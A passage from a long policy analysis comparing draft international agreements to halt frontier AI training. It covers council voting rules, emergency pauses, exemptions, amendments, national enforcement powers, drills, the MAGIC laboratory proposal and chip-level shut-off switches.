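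Scher and colleagues dropped that line of commentary in November, and their rule clearly requires approval. Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the training code uses only approved techniques, but nothing requires them to approve a run that passes.

Requiring signatures from American and Chinese inspectors gives the United States and China a great deal of power over everyone else. A French company that wants to train a medical model would have to open its code to inspectors from the two countries with the strongest AI industries, and either could turn it down without giving a reason. The technical body can create a "presumption of approval" for medical technology and other safe uses, but this covers only the technical body's own approval, and the text still requires the inspectors' signatures. If France later joined the Executive Council,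 it would gain a veto over the technical body but no inspector of its own, because Article IV names only the American and Chinese ones.

The inspectors' power ends once training starts, because they must give their approval before the run and the article doesn't let them withdraw it. If the Chinese inspector has second thoughts on day 7, China must persuade the technical body to order a pause. The technical body can also approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance. A company might describe a large change as a small one to avoid returning to the inspectors.

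### The argument over delegation to experts

Speed is the main reason to let experts act first. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows it is getting closer, so braking early is sensible. Scher used the comparison to argue for stopping development soon, but it also supports giving somebody the power to stop a particular run on incomplete evidence, because conclusive evidence may arrive only once the model is dangerous. Scher added that an international body should monitor medium-sized runs to understand why capabilities are rising and prevent further increases if necessary.

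Experts may also make better decisions. MIRI's commentary on the September draft acknowledges that world leaders may hesitate to give technical staff so much power, but says the experts may not trust politicians to settle difficult technical questions or keep up with a changing field. A diplomat with no technical background would struggle to judge whether a new training method justifies a lower threshold.

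But experts who act on weak evidence will often be wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 monitored runs are dangerous, and that a test flags nine of them but also flags one in ten of the harmless runs. The technical body would then pause 108 runs, 99 of them harmless. These numbers are invented, but any test for a rare danger has this problem unless it produces very few false alarms. Someone who thinks that a single dangerous model could cause human extinction may accept 99 mistaken pauses. The companies that bear the cost probably won't, especially when the pauses have no expiry date. MIRI warns in both drafts that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit to the public.

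The experts may not be independent either. In both drafts the council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the term once, so a Director-General who wants a second term has a reason to please its members. The September draft spreads the cost of the regular budget across all the parties, but under the November agreement only council members fund it, and at first those are the United States and China. A Director-General who paused a major American run would then be acting against one of the two governments that pay for the staff.

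MIRI recognises in its September commentary that states may distrust the agency for this reason. Governments might find it politically impossible to give an international organisation so much authority, or might suspect that its most powerful members control it. MIRI suggests two ways to reduce the trust that the treaty requires. The parties could centralise only the functions that must be central, such as setting training limits, and make their own arrangements for verification and enforcement. Or the treaty could begin with only the United States and China.

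The November agreement gives the United States and China a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to consent to a change. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. Such allies may share intelligence and planning, but each usually keeps the final say over its own forces. The veto gives the United States and China a similar position. It makes the agreement easier for them to accept, but it limits what the Director-General can do in an emergency and gives other states more reason to suspect that the experts answer to two governments.

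Some earlier proposals do not rely on expert judgement. Finke describes a scenario in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would be as fast as a halt ordered by a Director-General, and no state would have to trust an international body. But a state could withhold its key to hurt a competitor or win a concession in an unrelated dispute. The inspectors in the November agreement have a limited version of this power, since either can keep a training run from starting.

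MIRI also suggests using different procedures for different rules, depending on how much each rule matters and how quickly technology might force a change. The same idea could apply to pauses. The technical body could pause a single run without council approval, since that burdens only one company, while a pause on a whole class of runs would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

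## The votes that keep, loosen or end a halt

An emergency change to a compute limit expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council in MIRI's September treaty has fifteen members and decides by majority, while the council in the November agreement has two members, who must both agree. A widely supported measure that could survive under the September treaty could therefore lapse under the November agreement because one government refused.

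### Fifteen members and a majority

Five of the fifteen seats in MIRI's September draft belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty's parties elect the other ten members at an annual conference, with one vote each. The elected seats are divided among regions, in proportions that MIRI leaves to an annex. Elected members serve two-year terms, and half of their seats come up for election each year.

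The draft gives the five permanent members of the Security Council one vote each, like every other member, without the veto they have in the Council. The ten elected members could therefore outvote all five. Nothing in the draft stops a government from voting on a measure that affects its own companies.

The council needs a quorum of ten members to hold a valid vote. It tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes. A change stays in force if a majority of the members "present and voting" accept it, and otherwise the council rejects it.

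Suppose the Director-General has lowered the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and the council meets near the end of the thirty days. Keeping the lower cap takes eight votes if all fifteen members vote, and six if only ten attend and all of them vote. The draft doesn't define "present and voting", but in international organisations the phrase usually excludes members who abstain. If three of the ten abstained, only seven votes would count, and four countries could keep the lower cap in force for the whole world.

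MIRI's commentary describes a stricter rule, "a simple majority of Executive Council members", which would always require eight votes. The article would presumably prevail over the commentary, but a government that lost a vote by six to four would cite the commentary to argue that eight votes were needed.

A tie ends an emergency change. In the earlier example of a deadlocked council, seven members voted to keep a pause, seven voted to lift it and one abstained. If they had been voting on whether to keep a lower cap under the September rules, the cap would have lapsed, because seven is not a majority of fourteen. A tie could instead preserve a pause over "worrisome" capabilities. Such a pause continues until the agency considers the run safe, so the council would vote only if somebody proposed lifting it, and a tie would defeat that proposal.

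Opponents of a lower cap may do better by staying away than by voting. If all fifteen council members attend and six vote against the cap, it stays in force by nine votes to six. If those six are absent, the remaining nine are too few for a quorum, so the council cannot approve the lower cap and it expires. The drafters could prevent this by keeping an emergency change in force until a meeting with a quorum has voted on it.

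The change can also expire before the council votes. If the council first meets on day 30 and fails to reach consensus, it does not vote until day 31.

### Two members and consensus

In the November agreement, all "proactive" decisions of the council require consensus between its first two members, the United States and China. Either country can therefore end an emergency change on day thirty by refusing to agree to it. The council may invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they can't vote.

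Scher and colleagues don't specify what happens if one government says nothing. Diplomats often treat consensus as the absence of an objection, so American approval might be enough if China didn't reply. MIRI's 2026 summary describes the rule as "unanimous consensus", which suggests both governments must actively agree. If so, a government could end an emergency change by not replying, without opposing it in public.

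The council could reverse this by using another clause, which lets it delegate particular powers to the technical body, subject to each member's veto. If it delegated the approval due on day thirty, a lower cap could continue until the United States or China vetoed it, and the government that did so would have to take responsibility for ending the measure.

The council also needs consensus to adopt the technical body's budget, so either government could leave the body short of money by refusing to agree. The two must also agree on each new Director-General. If a term ended before they agreed on a successor, nobody could make an emergency change, because only the Director-General has that power and the agreement doesn't provide for an acting one.

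Scher and colleagues expect that the council may expand to include other powerful states, or states with particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. But each new member adds another veto. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting an emergency change, a council of two would approve it 81 per cent of the time, a council of five 59 per cent, and a council of fifteen 21 per cent. Under majority voting, the council of fifteen would almost certainly approve it. These figures are only illustrative, since real governments influence one another, but they show why a council that decides by consensus has to stay small.

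### Who gains from each rule

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the legal scholars Posner and Sykes on the basic trade-off. Requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach, but it also means the majority can override fewer states.

An emergency halt complicates this trade-off because it is already in force when the vote takes place. Requiring a large majority to keep the halt protects the companies that want to restart, while requiring one to end it protects people who fear the model. Before choosing a majority, a drafter therefore has to decide whether it is worse to end a halt too early or to keep it too long.

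The September rule favours countries without advanced AI companies. They would share the danger from a reckless training run abroad but lose relatively little if the council stopped it, and they could hold most of the elected seats. France, Russia and the United Kingdom also benefit, since they get permanent seats despite being far behind the United States and China in AI. If all fifteen members voted, the United States and China would need six allies to defeat a halt they both opposed.

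One objection is that countries with little to lose might support halts too readily. A government might also vote to stop a foreign company so that its own could catch up. And a great power that lost an important vote could ignore the result, so its lack of a veto would mean little. But it would then be openly breaking a treaty, whereas the November rule would let it end the halt lawfully.

The November rule favours the United States and China. Each can protect its own companies from an emergency change, even if every other government supports it. Other countries have to persuade one of the two to object on their behalf.

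MIRI's reasons for offering both councils have more to do with politics than with the danger, which it describes in almost the same words each time. The September draft illustrates what controls might look like if leaders around the world recognised the threat. Many countries would then share an interest in a treaty, and it would make sense to give them a say. The November agreement assumes that power over AI will stay where it is now. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement that lacked either country would therefore achieve little, while the two together could put pressure on most of the others to join.

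This is a good argument for making sure that both countries sign, but a weaker one for letting either cancel a halt alone. China would have little reason to object to a halt on an American training run, but the United States might object, and its objection would be enough to cancel the halt. Rivalry is more useful when someone wants to loosen the rules, because China would have good reason to refuse an American company's request to exceed the cap. Consensus therefore protects the standing cap much better than it protects an emergency measure.

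Other voting rules fall between those of the two councils. Forethought's overview mentions concurrent majorities, in which a proposal must win a majority in each of several groups of states. A simpler version for AI would be a council of fifteen that could keep a halt in force only with a majority that included the United States or China. Neither country could then end a halt alone, but the two together could. It is unclear whether either government would sign such a treaty.

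### Exemptions and higher limits

Both drafts allow exemptions for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. An exemption can permit a training run above the cap. Under the September draft, an exemption also needs a two-thirds vote of the council, which means ten votes if the threshold applies to all fifteen members, or seven if it applies only to those voting and ten members vote. Under the November draft, the technical body grants the exemption, which stands unless the United States or China vetoes it.

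A group of hospitals might want to train a model to find tumours in scans, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. Under the September draft, it would have to persuade the Director-General and then up to ten governments. Under the November agreement, it could get an exemption without any vote, but inspectors from the United States and China would still have to approve the run in writing. The agreement also sets no deadline for a veto, so the hospitals could spend months preparing and then lose their exemption.

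The September draft oddly requires two-thirds of the council to exempt one activity, but only a majority to raise the cap for everyone. Article XIV treats the thresholds as details that the staff may change with the council's approval. If six of ten governments backed the hospitals, that would be too few for an exemption, but those six could approve a new cap of 2 × 10^24 if the Director-General proposed it. The hospitals could then go ahead, and so could anyone else training a model of that size.

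Finke points out that raising a compute limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement. In September, six governments and the Director-General could raise the training cap that far, although formally changing the article's purpose requires every party's consent. A government that lost the vote could argue that a very large increase changes the article's purpose and so needs an amendment, but the draft doesn't specify how large the increase would have to be. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any increase and a simple majority for any reduction would solve most of the problem.

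The November agreement is less clear about who approves a permanent increase. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, while under Article XIV it "may change" definitions, subject to a veto. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that relaxing a threshold requires consensus, which fits Article III better. Under Article XIV, a higher cap could take effect before either government had agreed to it.

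| Decision | September 2025 draft treaty | November 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency change after thirty days | Majority of those voting | The United States and China must agree |
| Exempt one activity from the cap | Two-thirds of the council, if the Director-General considers it safe | Technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Raise the cap for everyone | Majority of those voting, on the Director-General's proposal | Technical body, unless either country vetoes it; the commentary requires consensus |
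| Remove the Director-General | Two-thirds of the council | The United States and China must agree |
| Change the voting rules | Every party must accept | The United States and China must agree |

### Amendments and review conferences

Any party to the September treaty may propose an amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering it, and then every party must accept it. With 150 parties, 50 would have to support considering the amendment, and any one party could then block it. The process is quicker if the Executive Council recommends the amendment, which then passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Governments that do nothing count as agreeing. Changes to the voting rules also need an amendment, so any state that benefits from the quorum rule, for example, could prevent the others from fixing it.

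Under the November agreement, an amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. Other parties may suggest changes but can't vote on them. The United States and China could therefore amend Article IV to let a joint American and Chinese laboratory train above the cap while the ban continued for everyone else. A country that objected could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its larger chip clusters.

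If only one of the two governments is under short-term pressure to relax the November agreement's rules, the other can refuse. This protection is much weaker if both want to relax the rules at the same time, perhaps because their economies are weak or because they both fear a third country. The September draft's articles would be harder to change in that situation, since every party has to consent, but a majority of the council could still change its compute limits.

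Both drafts schedule a review conference every three years. Under the September draft the parties meet in Geneva, and under the November draft the council convenes the conference and invites all the parties. Neither draft gives the conference a voting rule or the power to change a limit. If algorithms and data improve threefold a year, the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier, the computation needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold between conferences. MIRI accepts that the interval may need to be shorter.

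### Whether it is easier to stop than to restart

Both drafts make stopping easy because the Director-General and the technical staff can act before any vote. How hard it is to restart depends on which measure they used and, in the November agreement, on which country is involved.

In the September draft, a company affected by a lower cap can wait for it to expire without its government having to win a vote. A company affected by a pause must either convince the agency that its model is safe or have its government find a council majority willing to overrule the staff, assuming the council has that power.

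Under the November agreement, the veto makes a halted run easiest to restart in the United States and China, whichever measure stopped it. Scher and colleagues might answer that neither government would accept anything stricter, and they may be right.

The standing cap of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, needs no renewal. In November, China can keep an American company below the cap by refusing to agree to a higher one, and the United States can do the same to a Chinese company. In September, neither could do this without support from other members.

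### Conditions for lifting the restrictions

Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, so the restrictions continue until somebody changes them. Scher and colleagues think that this could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
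- Strong controls prevent people from misusing or spreading dangerous models.
- A cautious international project, monitored by the world's governments, is ready to carry out further development.

World leaders might add others, such as a plan for handling mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

These conditions appear in the report accompanying the agreement, not in its articles. Nobody is responsible for deciding when they have been met, and the United States and China could lift the restrictions without meeting any of them. MIRI left such conditions out of the September draft. It argued that governments can agree to stop a race without agreeing on what should come afterwards, and that trying to settle both would make a treaty harder to reach.

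Finke disagrees with leaving the question open, because governments will want to know how an agreement ends before they join it, and some people see the lack of consensus on this as a barrier to joining. Finke compares seven kinds of exit condition by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave to each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better, but governments may disagree about whether there has been enough.

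One of Finke's examples shows how difficult that judgement could be. Researchers paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. The testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A council that voted after the first test might have lifted its restrictions before the public test exposed the system's weaknesses.

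Finke also doubts Scher and colleagues' suggestion to make an international project a condition for lifting the restrictions. Such a project might become powerful enough to rival the states that created it, so few governments would want to build it and the condition might never be met. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. If the condition were an absence of accidents, someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

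Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. All parties would have to accept the conditions. If they didn't, they could agree to extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

This gives deadlock the opposite effect from the MIRI drafts. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, and the agreement presumably ends after five years. Under the November agreement, a government that wants to keep the restrictions can refuse every change, and the cap remains indefinitely. Someone who mainly fears extinction will prefer the November agreement, while someone who worries about losing new medicines, or about giving two governments permanent control over a technology,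 has reason to prefer Finke's plan. Finke's variation, in which a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions, would make deadlock less likely but bring back the argument over who belongs in the group.

A state could also leave early. Finke proposes four months' notice and requires the state to cite extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to compete. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took around that long to build. With twelve months' notice, as in both MIRI drafts, a party might still be bound by the limits when its new competitor began training. A shorter period reduces that risk but gives the remaining parties less time to respond to a state that is leaving in order to race.

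### Decision rules in the other drafts

Under Miotti's treaty, the parties review the compute cap every year in Geneva, but Article III doesn't specify how many of them must agree to change it. Without a rule, a single government could probably insist on unanimity, and the original cap would remain while the parties argued. Keeping that cap would be cautious if someone wanted to raise it, but dangerous if better algorithms had made it too high.

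Article VI would eventually transfer the decision to an international agency. The agency could adjust both of the treaty's thresholds, and it could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. This treaty is the only one of the texts that puts a condition for ending the moratorium in an article. But the same agency would be researching powerful AI and judging whether its own work was safe. Until the parties create the agency, the only formal way out of the treaty is to withdraw with six months' notice.

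Scholefield and colleagues don't describe how the parties to Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would vote. The treaty they propose, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, has no council that could settle a disagreement between AI safety institutes.

Unlike other drafts, which provide for a vote, *A Narrow Path* sets a time period. Its first phase consists of national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase adds international institutions, and the third is for work on AI that stays under human control. The plan's summary specifies no council or majority for moving from one phase to the next. If a government claimed after five years that its science was ready for the third phase, the others would need some way to decide whether it was right.

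CIGI's proposed framework convention would probably leave the vote on a halt to a later agreement. That would make it easier for governments to join, but they would have to negotiate the hardest rule after signing.

Publications in 2026 have so far developed these ideas more than replaced them. MIRI's summary in May kept the two-member council and described it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China. In July, a conference proceedings republished the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Finke's plan is new, but it consists of recommendations, without treaty articles. Its trigger, a limit on training computation, comes from the November agreement, and its envisioned signatories are China and the members of NATO. Finke relies on other researchers' methods for verifying the limit and warns that checking whether the parties have met the exit conditions may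 require different ones.

The table sets out what each draft provides.

| Draft | What sets off a halt | Who decides, and by what vote | How the limits loosen or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (Bilge, 2023) | Two compute limits | No vote in the published account by Scholefield and colleagues | Only a joint laboratory may exceed the lower limit |
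| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (Miotti, 2023) | Cap of 10^24 FLOP, or "highly dangerous" AI of any size | Yearly meeting of the parties; no voting rule | A future agency may lift the cap on "compelling evidence" of safety |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Development of AI that people can't control | No vote in the plan's summary | First phase designed to last 20 years |
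| Framework convention (CIGI, 2024) | Probably left to a later agreement | Probably left to a later agreement | Probably left to a later agreement |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Finding of unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes; no rule for disagreements | No stated way to end a pause; institutes may revise the threshold |
| September 2025 draft treaty | Cap of 10^24 FLOP, "worrisome" signs, or an emergency change | Fifteen members; majority of those voting; no veto | Majority to raise the cap; two-thirds for exemptions; every party for amendments |
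| November 2025 draft agreement | Cap of 10^24 FLOP, "worrisome" signs, or an emergency change | United States and China by consensus; each has a veto | Technical body grants exemptions, subject to veto; both countries must agree to amendments |
| Five-year agreement (Finke, 2026) | Limit on training computation | All parties must accept the exit conditions | Ends after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or a two-year extension |

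## How states would carry out a halt, and which laboratories would be exempt

Article I of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's September draft treaty, requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" dangerous development within its own borders. A council vote doesn't itself shut down any chips, so the treaty's agency depends on a government to stop a company, and the government needs a domestic law that lets it do so.

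### From the treaty body to the data centre

If the technical body decides to pause a training run, it informs the government of the country where the chips are. The government instructs a ministry or regulator, which contacts the developer, the data-centre operator or both. A developer that rents its chips can stop the run cleanly and save the half-trained model. The operator can cut the power without the developer's help, though this may interrupt other customers' work. If the developer owns the data centre, the regulator has no second company to contact.

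ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a model law for the United Kingdom, shows what the national part of this chain could look like. It lets the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, stop a company in two ways. The minister can issue a suspension notice if he or she reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that its work could contribute to superintelligence. The minister can also issue an emergency direction, even if there has been no breach, when an AI system is approaching a dangerous level of certain skills, including hacking and manipulating people. The direction lasts up to six months, and the minister must give Parliament reasons for each renewal. Anyone who ignores it without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison.

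In the earlier example of a 15-day run, the Home Secretary could stop training on the day testers found that the model could exploit unknown software flaws. A preservation notice could also forbid the company from deleting or altering the model while investigators examine it.

But the minister has to be convinced that the model is dangerous, and neither power mentions an order from a treaty body. If the technical body ordered a pause and the Home Secretary thought the model was harmless, the bill would give no legal ground for stopping the run, and Britain could break the treaty by following its own law. ControlAI could fix this by making a treaty order a sufficient reason for a direction. The time limits don't match either, since MIRI's pause over "worrisome" capabilities has no expiry date.

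The US government would have to rely on older laws to carry out a halt. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law among the more promising options. Congress wrote none of these to stop training runs. California's SB 53 deals with advanced AI and covers harms such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But according to an analysis in Just Security, it only requires companies to report how they reduce such risks, not to halt deployment.

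*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Aguirre, describes a halt that could start before Congress acts. The US executive branch would cite national security and ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The executive branch would also urge other countries to do the same and warn that the US might lift its own pause if they refused. The halt would depend heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation until mandatory oversight and licensing took effect, within about a year.

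### Emergency response plans and drills

Miotti's treaty is the only full treaty text with an article on preparing for an emergency. Article IV requires each state to develop at least one emergency response plan and show that it can quickly detect and stop dangerous development. A plan could also deal with a finished model that is spreading. For example, the state might make the developer withdraw its API, the connection through which customers' software uses the model. States must test their plans "at regular intervals" and share information from their monitoring. Article VIII adds a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for developers.

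The treaty doesn't specify how often states must hold the tests, how quickly they must stop a run, or who observes. A government could test its plan in private once every five years and announce that it had passed. Article V says that independent evaluators will need to investigate inside each country, but it leaves the terms to later negotiation.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that one major country first build the system at home. Developers would register every training run above a compute threshold, and a small government team would watch for danger and keep a direct line to company executives and researchers. Officials would hold a drill every few months. In one example, they pretend that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users commit highly dangerous cyberattacks, then contact OpenAI and take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Drills would also measure how long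 it takes to stop a training run.

Miotti and Wasil use the term "kill switch" for a system in which an official tells a developer or compute provider to stop, rather than shutting anything down directly. The system is cheap to set up, but it works only if the developer or provider receives the order and obeys it.

The time available to stop a run depends on the size of the cluster. A thousand H100s need about 29 days to reach the cap, so if officials are a day late, the run exceeds it by about 3 per cent. A hundred thousand H100s would reach the cap in seven hours. After 36 hours, the time the MIRI drafts allow for acknowledging a complaint, the larger cluster would have done about five times as many operations as the cap permits. At that size, a government would need to act before the run started or have someone on site who could stop it within hours.

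Unlike Article IV, ControlAI's bill sets a schedule. The Home Secretary would have to prepare plans within six months of the bill becoming law and test them at least every six months. The plans would coordinate the police, intelligence services and armed forces, and cover how the government would keep working if someone built a superintelligence.

The essay *The Scramble* predicts that governments won't have years to build a specialised bureaucracy. It compares the likely start of a superintelligence crisis to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when about fifteen people around President Kennedy made the key decisions over thirteen days with incomplete information. Leaders in such a crisis would probably bypass much of the chain described above. This weakens the case for elaborate procedures but makes drills more valuable, because leaders will need officials who already know whom to call and how long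 a shutdown takes.

### MAGIC and its exemption from the cap

A strict cap also stops researchers from training large models to study how to control them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory to solve this. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above a compute limit, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP.

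Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs by anyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that countries would not need new domestic monitoring systems for this, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. This requirement does little to stop a developer with its own data centre, although Hausenloy and colleagues also want states to track advanced chips and restrict their export.

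Miotti and Wasil also give MAGIC an emergency role. It would maintain the infrastructure that lets world leaders "swiftly halt AI development or deployment", including systems to detect danger and raise the alarm. The only laboratory allowed to train the largest models would also run the system for stopping dangerous ones. World leaders are supposed to oversee it, but neither paper explains how they would halt one of MAGIC's own training runs if its scientists disagreed.

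Critics object to the exemption because, if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, a dangerous system could escape from an international laboratory just as it could from a company or an army. They also see no good place to set the limit. If it is low enough to exceed safely, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if exceeding it might be dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't do so either. A ban without exceptions may also be easier to defend in public than one that requires people to trust a chosen group.

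Scher and colleagues take a similar view of a joint global project, at least for now. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

Supporters of MAGIC reply that it would work differently from today's companies. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, it would start with models about as capable as the largest in existence, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to make them provably safe. It would build more capable models slowly, and only after it had succeeded. If it couldn't prove its models were safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would have no competitors to race against, and it would keep its computers off the internet and subject its scientists to close security checks.

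This is a reasonable answer to the claim that it doesn't matter who builds the system. A laboratory that isn't racing can be more careful. But the answer depends on a kind of safety proof that Miotti and Wasil themselves say experts don't know how to produce. If MAGIC followed its own rule, it might spend years at its starting level, and the exemption would do little harm or good. The greater risk is that MAGIC would accept weaker evidence, because its members would be hoping for medical breakthroughs and large economic gains, and its staff would have joined to work on advanced AI.

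Safety research could also make AI more dangerous outside the laboratory. MAGIC might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if the method became public, developers could use it to make the largest models much more capable. They want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

The other drafts give laboratories less freedom. Bilge's joint laboratory would still face an upper limit. Miotti's treaty does not exempt MAGIC, which Miotti helped to propose, and it requires each party to prohibit both civilian and military systems above the cap. The future agency is supposed to study very powerful AI, but a laboratory in any member state would be subject to that state's ban, so the agency would apparently have to raise the cap for everyone before training a larger model itself. ControlAI's bill binds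 the Crown, so British government laboratories and the armed forces would also have to obey it.

### National regulators in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* begins with national institutions and laws, and has regulators license advanced AI. A regulator could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently, have a team fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

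Losing a licence for good would probably worry a large AI company more than a fine. Dissolving the company is a stranger remedy for a dangerous training run, because an auction of its assets might hand the chips, or even the half-trained model, to a competitor. ControlAI's later bill deals with this better. When a court convicts someone of developing superintelligence, it must order the forfeiture and destruction of the relevant models, code and hardware, unless investigators need them as evidence.

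ControlAI has also written a brief for national regulators, with three tiers of licence for models above certain compute thresholds. The American version would automatically approve a new application that closely resembles an existing licence and involves no significant increase in capability. This would save time, but someone would have to predict any increase in capability before training, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

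The plan calls for these regulators to have adequate independence from political decision-making. One critic argues that this is unrealistic in a one-party state, where regulators answer to political leaders and may also face pressure from local governments and companies. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. Its founder, Jack Ma, had alarmed the central authorities by publicly criticizing financial regulation.

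The Ant case shows that Chinese regulators can lack independence, but also that they can stop a very large company quickly when the leadership wants them to. A halt on AI training could benefit from the same speed. But a regulator that depends on national leaders is unlikely to stop a training run that those leaders want to continue.

Chinese local officials might protect a successful AI laboratory in their region even if Beijing supported the halt, because they gain from the investment and prestige it brings. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their industries. This changed when the central government sent its own inspectors.

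The critic sees some hope for the plan in China, and suggests aiming for competence, transparency and oversight because a fully independent regulator is out of reach. The main precedent is China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators sit within ministries led by the Communist Party but work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Central inspection teams could bypass local officials who were protecting an AI company. These changes would help with weak or corrupt enforcement, but they wouldn't protect a regulator from a national leadership that had decided to continue despite a halt.

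ControlAI's British bill gives the main powers to a politician, the Home Secretary, who may delegate enforcement to a public authority but remains responsible for it. This suggests that ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, no longer considers an independent regulator essential everywhere, though the bill isn't presented as a reply to the critique. A Home Secretary belongs to a government that may want AI companies to invest in Britain, and could hesitate for much the same reasons as an official in Hebei.

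### Shut-off switches and licensed chips

Hardware controls could make a halt depend on fewer of these people. MIRI mentions two options but adopts neither. Rival states could install shut-off switches in one another's clusters, so that each could stop the other's training, or chips could be made to work only with current licences from several parties.

A shut-off switch lets training continue until someone uses it, but a licence stops training unless every required party renews it. If the United States and China both had to license a cluster, either could end a run by letting its licence expire, without a vote or an order. A deadlock would therefore stop training, whereas under MIRI's November agreement a deadlock over an emergency change lets training resume.

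*Keep the Future Human* describes how a regulator might license a fixed amount of training, after which the chips would switch themselves off. If each licence covered 10^23 FLOP, a thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would need a new one about every three days, and a hundred thousand would need one every 42 minutes. The parties would have to automate renewals for a cluster that large, but the cluster couldn't run far past its limit while officials tried to reach each other. The essay also describes chips that can determine their location, and chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

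Both devices would let anyone who stole the keys or broke into the system shut down a country's data centres. Many of the chips there may be running hospital software or other services rather than training AI models. A state could also misuse its switch as leverage, as with the shared keys in Finke's scenario.

The simpler controls are much closer to use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated how ready each technology was in July 2025. Data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, scored "high", meaning no technological obstacle remained. Mechanisms built into chips scored "low", meaning no working prototype existed. Remote location tracking through hardware and methods for verifying that new chips contain the required mechanisms also scored "low". Chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently scored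 "medium", and could eventually let a government stop training without interrupting existing AI services.

These ratings were more than a year old by late 2026, and engineers may have made progress since. But a new prototype would not change the chips that companies already own. Barnett and colleagues wanted governments to develop the hardware before they needed it. A government that had to carry out a halt in 2026 would probably rely on switches at the data centre and on staff willing to use them.

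## How anyone would know that training has stopped

A company can report within minutes that it has obeyed a halt order, but other governments will want proof that the chips that were doing the training are now off or doing permitted work, and that no other chips have taken over the run. The second is harder to prove because it requires knowing where nearly all of the world's large groups of AI chips are. Both MIRI drafts therefore require states to find and register their chips long before anyone orders a halt.

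### Moving chips to declared sites

Article V of each draft applies to any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips form a group if they share a location, work on the same task or have fast connections between them. Three standard servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit if they are in the same building.

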